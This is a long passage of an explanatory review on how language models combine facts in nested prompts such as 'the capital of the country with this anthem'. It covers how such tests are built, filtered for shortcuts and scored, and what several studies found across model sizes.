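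There is another reason to doubt that Barron and White's result applies to models like Pythia. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text began to generalise once the text held more information than the models could store. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, Barron and White's largest model could store about 38 million bits, and its arithmetic data held less than 15,000. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model could store about 43 billion bits but trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which is several times too much to store even if each token carries only one bit. A real model cannot memorise everything, so it has to learn patterns. It can still memorise the small part of the text that matters here, the names of capitals, because they come up so often.

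### Words that appear together

Zhang and colleagues studied what a model learns from a plain statement of fact. They invented 20 countries, gave each an invented capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They then trained three existing models further: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma with 7 billion.

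Some copies of the models learned from plain statements, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", in ten different wordings. Other copies learned from indirect passages, which gave each of several cities a colour and then stated the colour of Andoria's capital. In these passages "Andoria" appeared as often with the wrong cities as with Copperton, so a model could not learn the fact just from how often the words appeared together.

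| Model and training text | "Which animal is Copperton famous for?" | "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 100% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, indirect | 100% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, plain | 100% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, indirect | 97.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B, plain | 100% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B, indirect | 95.0% | 81.2% |

Models trained on the plain statements answered simple questions perfectly but did poorly on two-hop ones. They were also largely insensitive to the word "not". A model gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". It had learned that the words belong together, which is enough for a one-hop prompt.

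The two kinds of knowledge also appeared to be stored in different layers. When the researchers undid the new training layer by layer, simple answers learned from plain statements depended mostly on the middle layers, while answers to questions that required reasoning depended on the lowest third. Resetting the upper two-thirds of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's layers and repeating the training on plain statements raised its two-hop score from 38.8% to 51.2%.

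The form of the text mattered far more than the size of the model. However, model size wasn't the only difference between the models, because the researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter model with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. All three models had also already finished their main training, and text about 20 invented countries can't reproduce the effect of years of varied writing about real ones. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) did study the main stage of training, and its models also failed to combine facts that they could recall separately 97% of the time.

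Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may learn common facts well in their main training because those facts appear in so many forms. If so, a large model's more usable capital-of relation could come from the variety of its training text, and its extra parameters might contribute little.

### How much can simple word statistics explain?

An n-gram is a run of n words. A program that only counts 5-grams in its training text can look up which word most often follows the last four words of a prompt, and after "capital of Peru is" that word is almost certainly "Lima". The program has no category of city and no capital-of relation. It would fail if the prompt identified Peru by its anthem, because the last four words would then be part of the song's title and "is", and "Lima" is unlikely to have followed those words in the training text.

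How closely do language models resemble such a program? Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the probability that each model gave to a word from the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it:

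log P(word) ≈ a + b × log(frequency) + c × log(5-gram probability) + d × similarity

With suitable values for a, b, c and d, this formula explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities for sentences outside their training text.

The 98% is a peak from early in training, when overall word frequency influenced the models most. The peak ranged from 86% to 98% across models. The fit then declined, most in the largest Pythia models, but never fell below 50% after the first steps of training. By then, the largest models were also starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, which Michaelov and colleagues take as a sign that their predictions had begun to reflect more complex cues.

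Explaining 98% of the variance in a model's probabilities doesn't mean explaining 98% of its answers. Much of that variance is between common words like "the" and rarer ones like "banana", and a formula can capture it while being useless for choosing between Zagreb and Split as the capital of Croatia. The test sentences also had no capitalised words after the first, so the study never scored the name of a country or a capital. Its result therefore can't be used to estimate how many factual completions come from word statistics. It does show that a model can predict ordinary text fairly well while staying close to such statistics, so good prediction in general is weak evidence that a model has concepts.

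### Tracing answers to the training text

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, did examine factual answers, using Pythia models of 13 million to 12 billion parameters and the public text on which they trained. From each test question and its answer, they took pairs of phrases with related meanings and counted how often both phrases appeared in the same training document. This gave an estimate of how strongly the text links them:

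P(answer phrase given question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

They called a model's behaviour memorisation to the extent that its probabilities rose and fell with these estimates, and generalisation to the extent that they did not. They also checked that the training text shared no long runs of words with the test questions, so the models could not recite the answers.

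| Task | Link between the model's probabilities and the phrase counts | Change as the models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Strongest of all the tasks | The link becomes stronger |
| Exam questions that test knowledge | Clear | The link becomes weaker |
| Exam questions that test reasoning | Generally weaker | The link becomes weaker |
| Translation | Not significant | The models write more phrase pairs that never appear together in the training text |
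| School mathematics | Not significant | The models' rankings differ more from the phrase counts |

Performance improved with size on all of these tasks, but the larger models followed the phrase counts more closely only on trivia. In a further experiment consistent with this pattern, Wang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for the trivia questions to be more or less like the training text. The 6.9-billion-parameter model answered 17% correctly with the familiar wording and 9% with the unfamiliar wording. The wording made almost no difference on school mathematics.

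Prompts about capitals are most like the trivia questions, so when a larger Pythia model completes more of these prompts, better memory is probably a large part of the reason. Biderman and colleagues found that the larger Pythia models came to do better on frequent terms, which supports this explanation.

The results for the other tasks are weaker evidence of generalisation than they appear. Because Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, a model that answered at random would count as generalising. The Pythia models got fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems right, so their answers there may have departed from the phrase counts more through error than through reasoning. The translation results are stronger evidence, because the larger models produced new phrase pairs and translated better.

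A model may have learned a concept even if its accuracy closely tracks how often the relevant phrases appear in its training data. A model with a general capital-of relation can only return capitals it has learned, and it learns frequently mentioned capitals best. On one-hop prompts, its accuracy would therefore track phrase counts much like that of a model that had only stored country-capital pairs. The two models' answers should differ on nested prompts where the description and the city rarely or never appear together in the training data.

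## How nested factual prompts are built and scored

Researchers often write a fact as a relation that takes one entity to another. Let e1 be the song "Lijepa naša domovino", and let r1 be the relation that takes a national anthem to its country. Then

r1(e1) = e2, where e2 is Croatia

A second fact begins with the entity that the first one led to. If r2 is the capital-of relation,

r2(e2) = e3, where e3 is Zagreb

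The answer to the nested prompt is r2(r1(e1)), the capital of the country with that anthem. The prompt contains the song and both relations, but not Croatia, the bridge entity. The inner description is the part of the prompt that identifies the country, and r2 is the outer relation.

This notation uses r2 for both the one-hop prompt "The capital of Croatia is" and the second half of the nested prompt, but a model might process the two differently. It could have a mechanism that retrieves Zagreb from the word "Croatia" but can't start from a country the model has only inferred internally.

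### Changing one part at a time

A wrong answer to one nested prompt could come from either step. Researchers can learn more by keeping one part of the prompt fixed and changing the other. Here the inner description stays the same while the outer relation changes:

| What the prompt asks about the country with this anthem | Answer | Another way to get the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Zagreb | Remembering a text that lists the anthem and the capital together |
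| Official language | Croatian | Recognising the language of the song's title |
| Currency | Euro | Guessing, since about twenty countries use it |
| Continent | Europe | Guessing, since there are so few continents |

If a model gets the language and the continent right but not the capital, it has probably identified Croatia, or at least recognised the title as Croatian, and has trouble with the second step. If it gets all four wrong, it more likely failed to identify the country. The table also shows that some outer relations are much weaker tests than others. Continent is a weak one, because a model that always answers "Europe" will be right about dozens of countries.

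The Compositional Celebrities dataset works this way on a larger scale. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) used 6,547 prompts from it, each about a celebrity's birthplace. The prompts cover 14 question types and use 117 countries as bridge entities. If a model fails on one question type for most celebrities, the outer relation is the likely problem, but if it fails on all 14 types for one celebrity, it probably can't identify where that person was born.

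The opposite design keeps the outer relation and changes the description. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes 1,385 landmarks and 743 parks, each mapped to its country and then to that country's capital. For example, the ruined palace Taq-i Kisra is mapped to Iraq and then to Baghdad. If a model knew all the facts but could identify capitals only from landmarks, its capital-of relation would work with only one kind of description and would fall well short of the generality constraint.

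Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts, unlike the ones above, do not mention countries or capitals. The model sees ten solved examples, each pairing a landmark with a city, and then a new landmark. The researchers left out the relations so as not to push the model towards solving the task in two steps. But a model may then fail because it has not worked out what the examples have in common, so scores from this format are hard to compare with scores from full sentences.

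Wrong answers can also show which step failed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses 20 nested questions to test three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models' typical mistake was to give the bridge entity as the answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, a model would answer "Denmark", which is the country and not its capital. Answering "Oslo" would be a different kind of failure, because the model would have named the capital of the wrong country.

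A careful test leaves out prompts whose intermediate and final answers are the same, because a model that stops at the intermediate answer would be marked correct. When a prompt asks for a country's capital, for example, Singapore and Luxembourg cause this problem because their capitals share their names. The same thing can happen with other relations. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks goes from a product to its maker and then to the maker's headquarters, and it includes the Toyota Alphard, made by Toyota, which has its headquarters in the city of Toyota.

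### From answers to composability

A model's accuracy on nested prompts depends on both knowing the facts and combining them, so researchers first test each fact separately. For the anthem example, they check whether the model correctly completes both "The country whose national anthem is 'Lijepa naša domovino' is" and "The capital of Croatia is". The first of these must give the anthem and ask for the country, as the nested prompt does, because a model that can name Croatia's anthem may still be unable to name the country when given the anthem.

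Next, researchers ask the nested question. If the model answers correctly, they check whether it could have done so without using the whole prompt. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) does this by deleting one of two parts of the prompt. In its example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono" when the song is removed, leaving "The spouse of the performer is", it may be naming a famous spouse. The other deletion removes the inner relation, leaving "The spouse of Imagine is". A model that answers "Yoko Ono" here may have a direct link between her and the song.

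Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 nested prompts built from Wikidata. For each of six models, they dropped every prompt that the model still answered correctly after either deletion. This removed about 8,000 prompts (10%) for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 11,700 (14%) for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The number removed did not rise consistently with size within model families. These percentages are shares of all prompts, including those the model gets wrong, so the share of correct answers removed could be much larger.

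The second deletion is strict enough to discard prompts that a model answers through the bridge entity. Given "The spouse of Imagine is", for example, a model might link the song to Lennon, as many people would, and reach Yoko Ono through him. Deleting the song can also exclude valid prompts. If a model answers "The capital of the country with this anthem is" with "Paris", the researchers discard every anthem prompt about France for that model, including any it would have answered by recognising "La Marseillaise". The remaining prompts are less open to shortcuts, but they include fewer famous cases.

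Composability is then a simple fraction, counted over the prompts that survive:

composability = prompts with both facts and the nested answer correct / prompts with both facts correct

Some researchers instead report the compositionality gap, which Khandelwal and Pavlick plot as the share of prompts the model gets wrong among those whose separate facts it knows. The gap equals 1 minus composability, so a gap of 58% is the same result as a composability of 42%.

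Here is an invented example. A researcher gives a model 200 nested prompts. The model knows both facts for 110 of them and answers 50 of those 110 correctly, which would be a composability of 45%. But for 6 of the 50, it also gives the right answer when the researcher deletes the inner description. The researcher removes these 6 from both counts:

composability = (50 − 6) / (110 − 6) = 44 / 104 = 42%

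This calculation excludes the 90 prompts for which the model lacks a fact. Correct answers to any of them would be a sign of guessing or a shortcut. The example assumes that none of the 60 prompts the model got wrong were guessable. If any were, the researcher should remove them too, because removing guessable prompts only when the model answers correctly would unfairly lower the score.

A result based on 104 prompts is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 52% under the usual approximation. A second model that scored 48% on a similar number of prompts would not be clearly better.

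Composability scores are harder to compare across models of different sizes, because each model is scored only on the prompts whose facts it knows. Suppose that a smaller model knows both facts for only 20 of the 200 prompts, nearly all of them about famous countries, and answers 12 of the 20 correctly. Its composability is 60%, so it appears to combine facts better than the larger model, which scored 42%. But the larger model's score includes many obscure countries, and it might have answered 17 of those same 20 prompts correctly. A fairer comparison uses only prompts whose facts every model knows. Yavuz took a similar approach when comparing the three models' internal workings, but only seven questions had been answered correctly by all three with reasonable confidence, so the sample was very small.

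The denominator can also include facts that the model got right by luck or by a heuristic. Saynova and colleagues found many such answers among the facts GPT-2 XL was assumed to have learned. If a model named Nairobi as Kenya's capital only by luck, it may fail the nested prompt because it lacks that fact, but the failure still counts against its ability to combine facts. Asking for each single fact in several wordings reduces this error.

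### Excluding entities that appeared together

Deleting words from a prompt reveals some shortcuts, but it cannot show where they came from. In their study of reasoning without shortcuts, first posted in 2024 and published in July 2025, Yang and colleagues tried to rule them out in advance. Their main example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. In the notation above:

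- e1 is Scarlett Johansson, and r1 takes a person to their year of birth.
- e2, the bridge entity, is 1984.
- r2 takes a year to the country that hosted the Summer Olympics, so e3 is the United States.

Johansson is American, so many texts mention both her and the United States. A model could learn this association and answer the prompt correctly without knowing when she was born or where any Olympics took place. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded prompts whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The rule doesn't apply to neighbouring entities, because a model can't learn the two facts unless Johansson appears with 1984, and 1984 with the United States, in the training data.

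They also chose the relations and facts carefully and removed cases in which a model might guess the answer or exploit a partial match. For instance, if the answer to a question about the University of Nairobi were "Nairobi", the model could get it right by copying part of the name. The resulting dataset is called SOCRATES, a loose abbreviation of "shortcut-free latent reasoning". "Latent" means that the model has to find the bridge entity without writing it out.

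The best models reached a composability of 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Composability counts only prompts whose separate facts the model knows, so the low score for years means that the models usually failed to combine the facts, not that they didn't know the birth years or Olympic hosts.

The 80% result for countries is strong evidence that the best models can identify a country from a description and then use it to look up something else. As far as the researchers could tell, the paired entities had never appeared together in the training text, so stored links between descriptions and answers would not produce this result. But the 5% result for years rules out a general ability to combine any two facts. Finding Scarlett Johansson's birth year and then the host of the 1984 Olympics has the same logical structure as finding a person's country and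 then its capital, yet the models did far worse when the linking fact was a year.

It also makes an overall average nearly meaningless. If a test had equal numbers of country and year prompts, and a model knew the facts for all of them, these two rates would give it a composability of about 43%, which would not describe its performance on either kind of prompt. Adding more country prompts would raise the average even if the model stayed the same.

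Yang and colleagues reported several other findings:

- Models did much better when they could write out the steps before answering.
- Hidden states represented the bridge entity more often for the kinds of prompt that had higher composability. This is what one would expect if models find the bridge entity on the way to the answer, although a correlation of this kind cannot show that they use it.
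- The ability to combine facts internally emerged during pretraining, the main stage of a model's training.

The last finding concerns how much text a model was trained on, so it doesn't show what happens as the number of parameters grows. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites this study but still says it is unclear how the ability scales with model size. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller compositionality gap in larger models, but on tasks that were not filtered in the same way.

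Countries may be so much easier than years because people constantly write about things by way of their countries. An article about a Kenyan company may mention the country's currency, president and capital, whereas few texts go from an actress to her birth year and then to the Olympics. A model would then get far more practice at using countries as a middle step. An experiment by Karmim and colleagues makes this more plausible. They trained models on facts about people but left one group of people out of all the training text that combined facts. The models learned the single facts about this group almost perfectly, but their accuracy on two-hop questions about it stayed at chance, even after extra training on two-hop questions about other people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the failure came from the training text, not from a lack of capacity. But their bridge entities were not countries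 in ordinary prose, so the experiment does not show that this explains the 80%.

If that explanation is right, a low score on nested prompts doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the relevant concept. A model could have a good concept of a year and still score 5%, because its training never required it to look up a year internally and then use it.

### How much shortcuts inflate scores

A model that is fairly weak at combining facts can still score highly on a test if prompts it can answer through shortcuts aren't filtered out. Balesni and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues as evidence that memorised answers can explain most, though not all, of models' success on earlier tests.

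Knowledge-editing experiments give another estimate of how common shortcuts are. A researcher changes one stored fact, such as the country where a person was born, and then asks a nested question that depends on it. A model that goes through the bridge entity should change its answer, while one with a direct link will tend to repeat the old one. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes about 20% of the failures in such tests to shortcuts, particularly where the entities often appeared together in the training text. This is a share of failures after editing, so it cannot be subtracted from a composability score, but it does support the rule of excluding entities that appear together.

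### What a search of the training text can miss

That rule's reliability depends on how well researchers can search the training text. When that text is private, they have to search public text and hope that it is similar enough, but a pair that never appears together in the public text may well do so in the private text. Balesni and colleagues argue that filtering documents at this scale is so difficult that nobody can draw firm conclusions about the role of memorisation.

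Even when the training text is public, a search finds only the names the researcher thought of. A search for "Warsaw" will miss a Polish article about "Warszawa", and a search for "Lijepa naša domovino" will miss a page that calls the anthem "Our Beautiful Homeland". The researcher must also decide how close two names must be to count as appearing together. Searching whole documents is safer than searching sentences. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two newly learned facts if both had appeared in the same document, and a document-level search would catch such a document because it contains both the first and last entities.

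A strict search would rule out most prompts that go from an anthem to a capital, because encyclopaedia entries give both. The remaining prompts are likely to involve a less famous person or place that few texts mention alongside the answer. The 80% figure for countries therefore applies to unusual combinations of facts. This is useful for testing generalisation, but it means that familiar examples like the anthem are better as illustrations of the method than as evidence.

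### Stock phrases that work as names

Some prompts built from two facts are close to one-hop prompts in practice. Greenblatt gives an example in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*: "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" Formally, the model has to identify Andrew Johnson and then recall his birthday. But writers so often refer to presidents by number that "17th US president" is almost another name for Johnson, and a model can identify him as soon as it reads the phrase.

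Phrases for countries can work in the same way. The prompt "The capital of the Land of the Rising Sun is" refers to Japan by a nickname. A correct answer shows that the model knows the nickname, but otherwise shows little more than a correct answer to "The capital of Japan is" would.

Excluding prompts whose first and last entities appeared together does not solve this problem, because a stock phrase is an unusually strong link between the inner description and the bridge entity. For example, "17th US president" could pass the search if no text had put the phrase near Johnson's birthday.

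The line between a description and a name is not sharp. "The country where Tokyo is located" is not a stock phrase, but "Tokyo" and "Japan" appear together so often that a model must need very little computation to find the bridge entity, Japan. Researchers could sort prompts by how often the description appears with the bridge entity and report composability separately for common and rare descriptions. If a model succeeds only on the common ones, it may have learned them as extra names for each country without being able to identify a country from a description.

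Greenblatt wrote his own questions so that each step would require some recall. Instead of naming a year, for example, he asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Very few texts can have linked that element to that prize. He also chose types of question with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, which rules out questions about continents, for example. He applied the same limit to the intermediate answers. But his questions are highly artificial and contain a small sum as well as two facts, so a model might fail them for reasons unrelated to its concepts.

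The choice of facts affects scores even under these rules. When Greenblatt switched to two-hop questions about facts he thought were better known, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, narrowing the gap between them from 29 percentage points to 1.

### Answers with several correct forms

A program usually scores each answer by comparing it with a stored one, but many facts have more than one correct form. Yavuz lists "England" as the country of the city where the Beatles formed, and "Scotland" as the birthplace of the creator of Sherlock Holmes. "The United Kingdom" would be true in both cases. "Kyiv" and "Kiev" are the same city, and a program that accepts only one spelling will mark the other wrong. A list of accepted answers helps, but someone has to think of every form in advance.

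Many experiments score only the first token of the answer, because its probabilities are easy to read off. This can count a wrong answer as correct when several capitals start with the same word, as with San José, San Salvador and San Marino, or Port Louis, Port Moresby and Port-au-Prince. It can also be too strict. When Yavuz counted how often a model began its answer with "Einstein", the rule excluded replies that began "Albert Einstein was born".

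The questions can be checked by letting a strong model reason in writing before it answers. Claude Opus 4.5 then got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right, and 99.7% of the single facts. The few errors appeared to be the model's own, so faulty questions or unlisted forms of a correct answer could not explain much of its failure when it had to answer immediately.

### Sensitivity to wording

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) warns that small changes in the wording of factual questions and comparisons can change a model's answer. Yavuz's results show how wording affects composability. Each of the 20 nested questions came in more than one wording. Two of the models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B, knew all the single facts.

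| Model | Correct with the first wording | Correct with the second wording | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Gemma got the same total score with both wordings, but its results on 4 of the 20 questions changed with the wording. It solved two questions only in the first wording and two others only in the second. Twenty questions are too few to estimate how much wording matters in general, but this example shows that a model can get the same total without answering consistently.

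The wording of the answer also matters when a model chooses between several options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested this on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The researchers replaced each correct option with the paraphrase the model scored highest and left the wrong options unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. They conclude that many apparent errors come from phrasing rather than missing knowledge.

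Part of that gain may come from the method, because if only the correct option gets several chances to score well, it will win more often even when the model is guessing. The size of the effect is also specific to multiple-choice questions, where the options are often whole phrases. The name of a capital can be reworded in far fewer ways than a phrase can, though the inner description in a nested prompt can be reworded in many.

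A larger model may score higher than a smaller one because it copes better with awkward sentences. A small model might have both facts and the capital-of relation but fail to follow the grammar of "The capital of the country whose national anthem is 'Lijepa naša domovino' is". Testing several wordings at every size would help to separate trouble with grammar from missing knowledge, provided that the researcher decides beforehand how to combine the results. Counting a question as solved if any wording works rewards lucky guesses, while requiring every wording to work penalises a model for a single clumsy sentence. For Gemma, the first rule gives 65% and the second gives 45% on the same answers.

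## What nested prompts show across model sizes

In an influential early study, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether composability rises with model size, as it should if larger models are better at combining facts. They ran their 45,595 nested prompts on three Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it. The models are old now, but the study is still useful because it measured the two steps separately, which scoring answers as right or wrong cannot do.

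### Finding the bridge entity and using it

In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test whether a model had identified him, the researchers converted the hidden state at the end of the song's title into word probabilities and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced the song with "Thriller", which Michael Jackson sang. If the model identifies the singer, that probability should be higher after "Superstition" than after "Thriller".

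A model could also pass this test just by associating the song with the singer. So in a second version, the researchers kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The song is in both prompts, so a higher probability after "the singer of" suggests the model also used the relation. In both versions, a model without the ability would pass about half the time by chance.

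For the second step, they compared the model's next-word probabilities after the nested prompt with those after the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½ H(nested, one-hop) − ½ H(one-hop, nested)

Here H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart, so higher consistency means more similar answers. The researchers then nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the probability of "Stevie Wonder" and checked whether consistency rose, as it should if the model uses the bridge entity to answer. Chance is again 50%.

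Overall, Yang and colleagues found evidence of the first step in about 70% of cases, the second in about 60%, and both together in about 40%, where chance would give 25%. The table shows each model's figures at the layer where the effect was strongest.

| Step | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the bridge entity (song or other starting point changed) | 71% | 72% | 78% |
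| Finds the bridge entity (relation changed) | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Uses the bridge entity | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The same split appears across the 52 prompt types. When the starting point was changed, the number of types that showed the first step in more than 80% of prompts rose from 18 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. The number that showed the second step that often fell from 10 to 5.

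The figure for both steps together is weaker evidence than it looks. In the smallest model, the first step succeeded in 71% of prompts and the second in 64%. If the two steps were independent, both would succeed in about 45% of prompts, and the researchers measured 46%. This comparison is rough, because the best layer can differ between steps, but it suggests that 25% is too low a baseline. The effect of the nudge is better evidence that models use the bridge entity.

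Prompts about countries gave some of the strongest results. In one type, the model must name the president of the country with a given anthem. The three models, from smallest to largest, showed the first step in 97%, 92% and 100% of these prompts when the anthem changed, and in 87%, 87% and 89% when the relation changed. They showed the second step in 84%, 89% and 82%. The dataset has only 38 prompts of this type, so the difference between 84% and 82% is a single prompt.

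Results were also strong for prompts asking for a country's anthem. Both steps succeeded in 68%, 82% and 66% of these prompts when the starting point was changed, and in 74%, 82% and 68% when the relation was changed. The paper labels this type as identifying the country by its capital, but its example identifies Malawi by its president. Fewer than 200 of the 45,595 prompts ask for a capital, so the overall averages provide very little evidence about the capital-of relation.

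These results suggest that a model with 7 billion parameters can already go from a description to a country and then to another fact about that country. They do not show how often it answers correctly, because the second test counts a tiny increase in consistency the same as a large one. The test also changes only one layer at a time, at one position in the text, and the largest model may use more of its 80 layers for this step. Yang and colleagues say their figures might be a lower bound. Larger models could therefore still answer more nested prompts correctly, even though the test found no improvement in the second step.

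### Results from commercial models

Greenblatt did score answers in the January 2026 study whose questions the previous section described. The questions link facts about chemical elements, ages at death, prize winners and US states. One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state whose position in the order of statehood equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Gemini 3 Pro got this right without writing out any steps. It failed to name the flower of the state that matches nickel. Nickel is element 28, Texas was the 28th state, and its flower is the bluebonnet.

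| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, so GPT-4's three-hop result is not evidence of any ability, and Opus 4's is weak evidence. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 got these scores with the help of the meaningless count from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score fell to 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% on two-hop questions and 5% on three-hop ones. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the count, so the models evidently held many facts that they could not combine in the positions normally available.

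Two related sets of questions help locate the difficulty. The easier questions ask for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. The harder questions ask for the element whose atomic number is the sum. For instance, Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube is 82, so the answer is lead. Opus 4.5 got 7.3% of these right and Gemini 3 Pro got 36.0%.

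Any model as strong as Opus 4.5 can name element 82 when asked directly. In the harder set, it has to recall the element from a number it has only worked out internally, and with this extra step Opus 4.5 went from mostly right to almost always wrong. The two sets don't use exactly the same facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The drop fits the Llama-2 results, in which using the bridge entity was also the step that did not improve.

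Greenblatt's results show clear progress between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they cannot show that size caused it, because the models come from three companies and differ in training text, design and training after the main stage. The scores cover all questions rather than measuring composability, so GPT-4 may have scored lower partly because it lacked some of the facts. Opus 4 also beat the newer Opus 4.5. Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that Gemini 3 Pro's scores are much too high, because OpenRouter, the outside service he used to run the model, may not have passed on some of its reasoning.

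None of the questions asks for the capital of a country. Their links are mostly numbers, which seem much harder for models to use internally than countries are. A model could score badly on these questions and still correctly complete most prompts about anthems and capitals.

### One family at several sizes

Comparing models within one family is a fairer test of size, and Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with Llama 3 and OLMo 2. They measured the compositionality gap, the share of prompts a model gets wrong even though it knows the separate facts. The gap fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion.

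The gains became smaller as the models grew. The Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters showed no gain over the one with 70 billion, but only the larger model had been trained to follow instructions, so size was not the only difference.

These figures pool four tasks of 100 prompts each. Two are factual and ask for the capital of a park's country and the birth year of a book's author. The other two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite and the result of adding 100 to a number and doubling the sum. Pooling makes model sizes harder to compare, because a small model that knows few authors' birth years is scored mostly on the other three tasks, while a large model is scored on more of the book prompts.

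The prompts also give only solved examples and never state the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it. Some of the large models' failures therefore probably occurred because they couldn't infer the task from the examples.

Reasoning models also showed a gap. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that can reason at that length should have little trouble combining two facts it knows, so something else about the prompts must have caused at least some of the errors.

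Biran and colleagues provide a rougher comparison from prompts they had filtered to remove guesses. For each model, they collected nested prompts that it answered correctly and whose bridge entity it could also identify. They kept at most 100 prompts for each type of bridge entity.

| Family | Smaller model | Correct prompts kept | Larger model | Correct prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 | 13 billion | 554 |
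| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 379 | 70 billion | 656 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 173 | 12 billion | 172 |

These are counts, not composability scores, so larger models may have gained partly by knowing more facts. The limit of 100 also hides some of the difference. Pythia, the model family best suited to comparing sizes, can barely do the task. Its models produced fewer than 200 usable correct answers from about 73,000 prompts each, and nearly doubling the number of parameters made no difference.

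Other studies found smaller effects of size. In their shortcut-free test of 41 models, Yang and colleagues found that composability rose only slightly with size, although it rose clearly when the models could write out the steps. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model combined facts it already knew 61% of the time, but that doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the score for newly taught facts only from 30% to 38%.

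Yavuz found that a small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, correctly answered 12 of 20 nested questions (60%) in their first wording. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured only 28% for a Llama 3 model of the same size. Yavuz's questions are about very famous things and state the relations in full, and some allow a shortcut. One goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, but a model can skip France because the tower is in Paris. A 1-billion-parameter model can therefore look capable or incapable depending on the prompts.

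Karmim and colleagues ran their test about invented people on models with the GPT-2 architecture at three sizes: 124, 354 and 774 million parameters. Some of these people were left out of all text that combined facts. When asked about them, models of all three sizes answered 93% or 94% of one-hop questions correctly, but only 1% of two-hop questions.

The smallest model did much better on people whose combined facts were in its training text, answering up to 76% of two-hop questions correctly. It may have stored many of those combined facts directly, and Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations specific to each person. More parameters did not make up for missing training text in this experiment, at least below a billion parameters. The experiment can't show whether a model with 70 billion parameters would have done better.

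### When the prompt supplies the facts

All of these tests require a model to recall facts from training, but the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models* states every fact in the prompt. The prompt gives three people's birth years and matches three other people to them, so guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

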